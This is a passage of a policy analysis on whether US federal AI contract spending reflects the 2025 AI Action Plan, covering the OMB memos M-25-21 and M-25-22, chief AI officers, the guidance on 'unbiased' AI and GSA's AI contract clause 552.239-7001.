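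Purchases also take time to prepare. The Army agreed to its $10 billion terms with Palantir about a week after the plan came out, too soon for officials to have started combining the 75 earlier awards it covers only after the plan's release. The Defense Department signed the first of its four $200 million agreements with AI companies, the one with OpenAI, in June 2025, before the plan's release. The other three followed in July, so it had presumably been negotiating them for some time. Budgets take even longer, and the first one agencies began after the plan is for fiscal 2028. They can move existing money to AI sooner, but probably not on the scale of the Brookings totals.

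Two points support the Brookings analysis. Agencies may have added money to older contracts after July 2025, so some of the obligations on contracts from 2024 could still be a response to the plan. The administration had also been pressing agencies to adopt AI since early 2025. If the claim were that the administration sped up spending and that the plan summarised its approach, 14 months of contracts would support it instead of eight. I would still want to see the monthly figures.

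Denford and colleagues make a similar mistake about an earlier president. They say that in 2022 they found "a chaotic spending profile under then-President Biden", but by their own dates, the first batch ran from October 2016 to January 2022. Trump was president for 48 of those 63 months, and Biden for about 12.

### The budget office's memos

The two April 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, are more specific than the plan about how agencies should use and buy AI, so the contracts are more likely to match them. But the memos came out more than three months before the plan, which refers to them as progress already made, so any purchases they prompted are evidence of the administration's influence, not the plan's.

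The memo on AI use is the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, share their code and data, and prefer American products. Agencies must also publish AI strategies and take precautions with "high-impact" systems.

The new memo changed less than the administration's language about red tape suggests. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared it with the Biden memo it replaced. Both require risk assessments, testing before use, human oversight and independent review. The new memo gives agencies more discretion, drops the right to opt out of some AI decisions, and exempts small, temporary pilot projects from the full precautions.

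The pilot exemption could lead to more small contracts, which would fit the Brookings data, where many vendors have only one or two contracts. But that pattern already existed in 2022. The memo also doesn't cover AI used in national security systems (broadly, those for intelligence, military command and weapons), so it can't explain much of the defense growth.

The preference for American products is just as hard to test. All five large vendors that Dawson and colleagues name are American, but agencies were buying from such firms long before the memo.

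*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo on purchasing, requires the contracts it covers to settle who owns the data and the results. The contracts must also protect agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor. Vendors can't use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and agencies must be able to test a system regularly on data the vendor hasn't seen.

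If the Coastal Survey had bought Tidewater's software under this memo, it could have kept back a few thousand photographs of sea walls to check the software's accuracy each quarter. The contract might also have required Tidewater to hand over its data in a format a competitor could use.

The Brookings data would not show any of this, because these terms are in the body of a contract and the data come from summary records. A researcher could instead read the solicitations that agencies published after September 2025 and count how many include the required terms. Even that would miss a lot of defense work, since this memo also excludes national security systems and intelligence agencies. It also excludes most AI research and ordinary products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

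Whether a deal follows the administration's policy can depend on which document it is judged against. Some well-known deals fit the plan's push for adoption but fit poorly with the purchasing memo, which suggests favouring vendors that don't use exclusive discounts, bulk pricing or other arrangements to concentrate an agency's spending. The Army's agreement with Palantir puts 75 awards under one vendor, and the OneGov deals offered chatbots for $1. Both came before the memo applied to new solicitations, so they didn't break its rules.

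Buyers also did not necessarily follow the White House's memos. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required of agencies under key federal AI policies could be verified as carried out. Most agencies published their plans for complying with M-25-21 in September and October 2025, and some were still working out basic procedures.

### Purchases that match the plan

The programs that best match the plan cost very little. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to general-purpose AI and is close to the toolbox the plan describes. The OneGov discounts match the plan's action on giving employees access to language models. Both programs followed within weeks of the plan, so the plan probably didn't start them, though it may have helped them.

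Total spending is a poor guide to how well agencies are following this part of the plan. An agency that signed up for a $1 chatbot followed it almost exactly, while a multibillion-dollar defense agreement could add far more to the total without matching any particular action in the plan. The share of employees with access to a language model, and how often they use it, would be far more useful measures.

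### Chief AI officers

The plan also calls for the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council to become the main place where agencies coordinate their AI work. This, too, was partly under way. The April memo on AI use required each agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days, and GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reported that the budget office had 90 days to set up the council.

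Brookings' June article on these officials linked the contract totals to a move from planning to operations. The council's membership is evidence about priorities, but not about what any agency bought. A change in membership could well affect what agencies buy, though. For example, a former technology executive might favour commercial products, while a career official might know more about writing contracts.

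The job also varies widely between agencies. The memo lets an agency give it to an existing official with significant AI expertise, such as its chief information officer. According to Langevin, some holders are career officials with their own staff, while others are temporary or also have unrelated duties. A title on a membership list may therefore be a poor guide to someone's influence over purchases.

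One could test whether buying changed more at agencies that replaced their chief AI officer in 2025 than at agencies that kept theirs. The test would be weak, because the batch covers only 28 agencies and one of them has almost all the money. It would still be better than comparing the council as a whole with the government's total spending, since both would have changed in 2025 for many other reasons.

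### The rules on "unbiased" AI

The plan's demand for models free of ideological bias can be traced most of the way from policy to contract. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the plan, covering data center permits, exports of AI technology, and "woke AI" in the federal government. The order on "woke AI" is the only one that is mainly about what agencies buy.

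The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on that order on 11 December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its two principles are that language models should be truthful and admit uncertainty, and that they should be politically neutral unless a user asks otherwise. Agencies must put matching requirements into any new solicitation or order for a language model. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend a contract.

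At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Many developers already publish most of this, so a contract could satisfy the guidance without any change to the model. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

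The guidance can have affected only a small part of the third batch. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, about three weeks before the batch ended. The Department of Energy (2026) set its department-wide policy in a letter in May. National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The requirements also don't cover other kinds of AI, such as the Coastal Survey's image-recognition software, unless an agency chooses to include them.

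### GSA's contract clause

GSA has gone further by writing a standard clause for AI contracts. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to all contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of approved vendors from which agencies order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After industry requests, GSA extended the comment deadline and left the clause out of its next update, the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

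A second draft came out in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes substantial changes, including a narrower focus on language models, protection for trade secrets and a chance for vendors to fix problems before GSA ends a contract.

Companies still objected, and some appealed to the administration's own aims. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it anti-commercial and contrary to the administration's priorities, and thought it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so they couldn't meet the obligations and agencies would have to do without their models.

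Palantir and Nvidia were right that the plan's aims conflict, though they had a financial interest in weaker rules. The plan aims to cut red tape, increase the use of open models, and have agencies refuse models with an ideological bias. Enforcing the last aim means adding conditions to contracts, so a contract with strict neutrality terms would serve that aim but add red tape.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", so contracting officers could use it immediately, before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes. The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, and it binds subcontractors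 only if they handle government data. Fully open models are exempt from the rules on foreign control, but models whose publishers release only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are not, even though the administration set out to encourage open-weight models.

Vendors must also report within seven days any change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. This partly addresses the D.C. Circuit's worry in the Anthropic case that a company can alter a model's behaviour by retraining it.

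The clause still leaves room for political judgements. Agencies can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask for documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call content ideological as an excuse to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for political pressure, but less than in the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. She added that GSA's options were limited because the executive order still binds agencies.

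The clause is probably the clearest example of the administration's AI policy appearing in contract wording, but the plan is only one of the clause's sources. According to Wiley, GSA issued the first draft under the April 2025 purchasing memo. The final version came out 14 months after the plan, without most of the language about bias.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, too late to have affected the third batch as the authors counted it. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts, so some from the batch may yet include it. Researchers who can obtain the contracts themselves will be able to check for the clause by its number, 552.239-7001, but searching contract descriptions for "AI" would not show which contracts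 include it.
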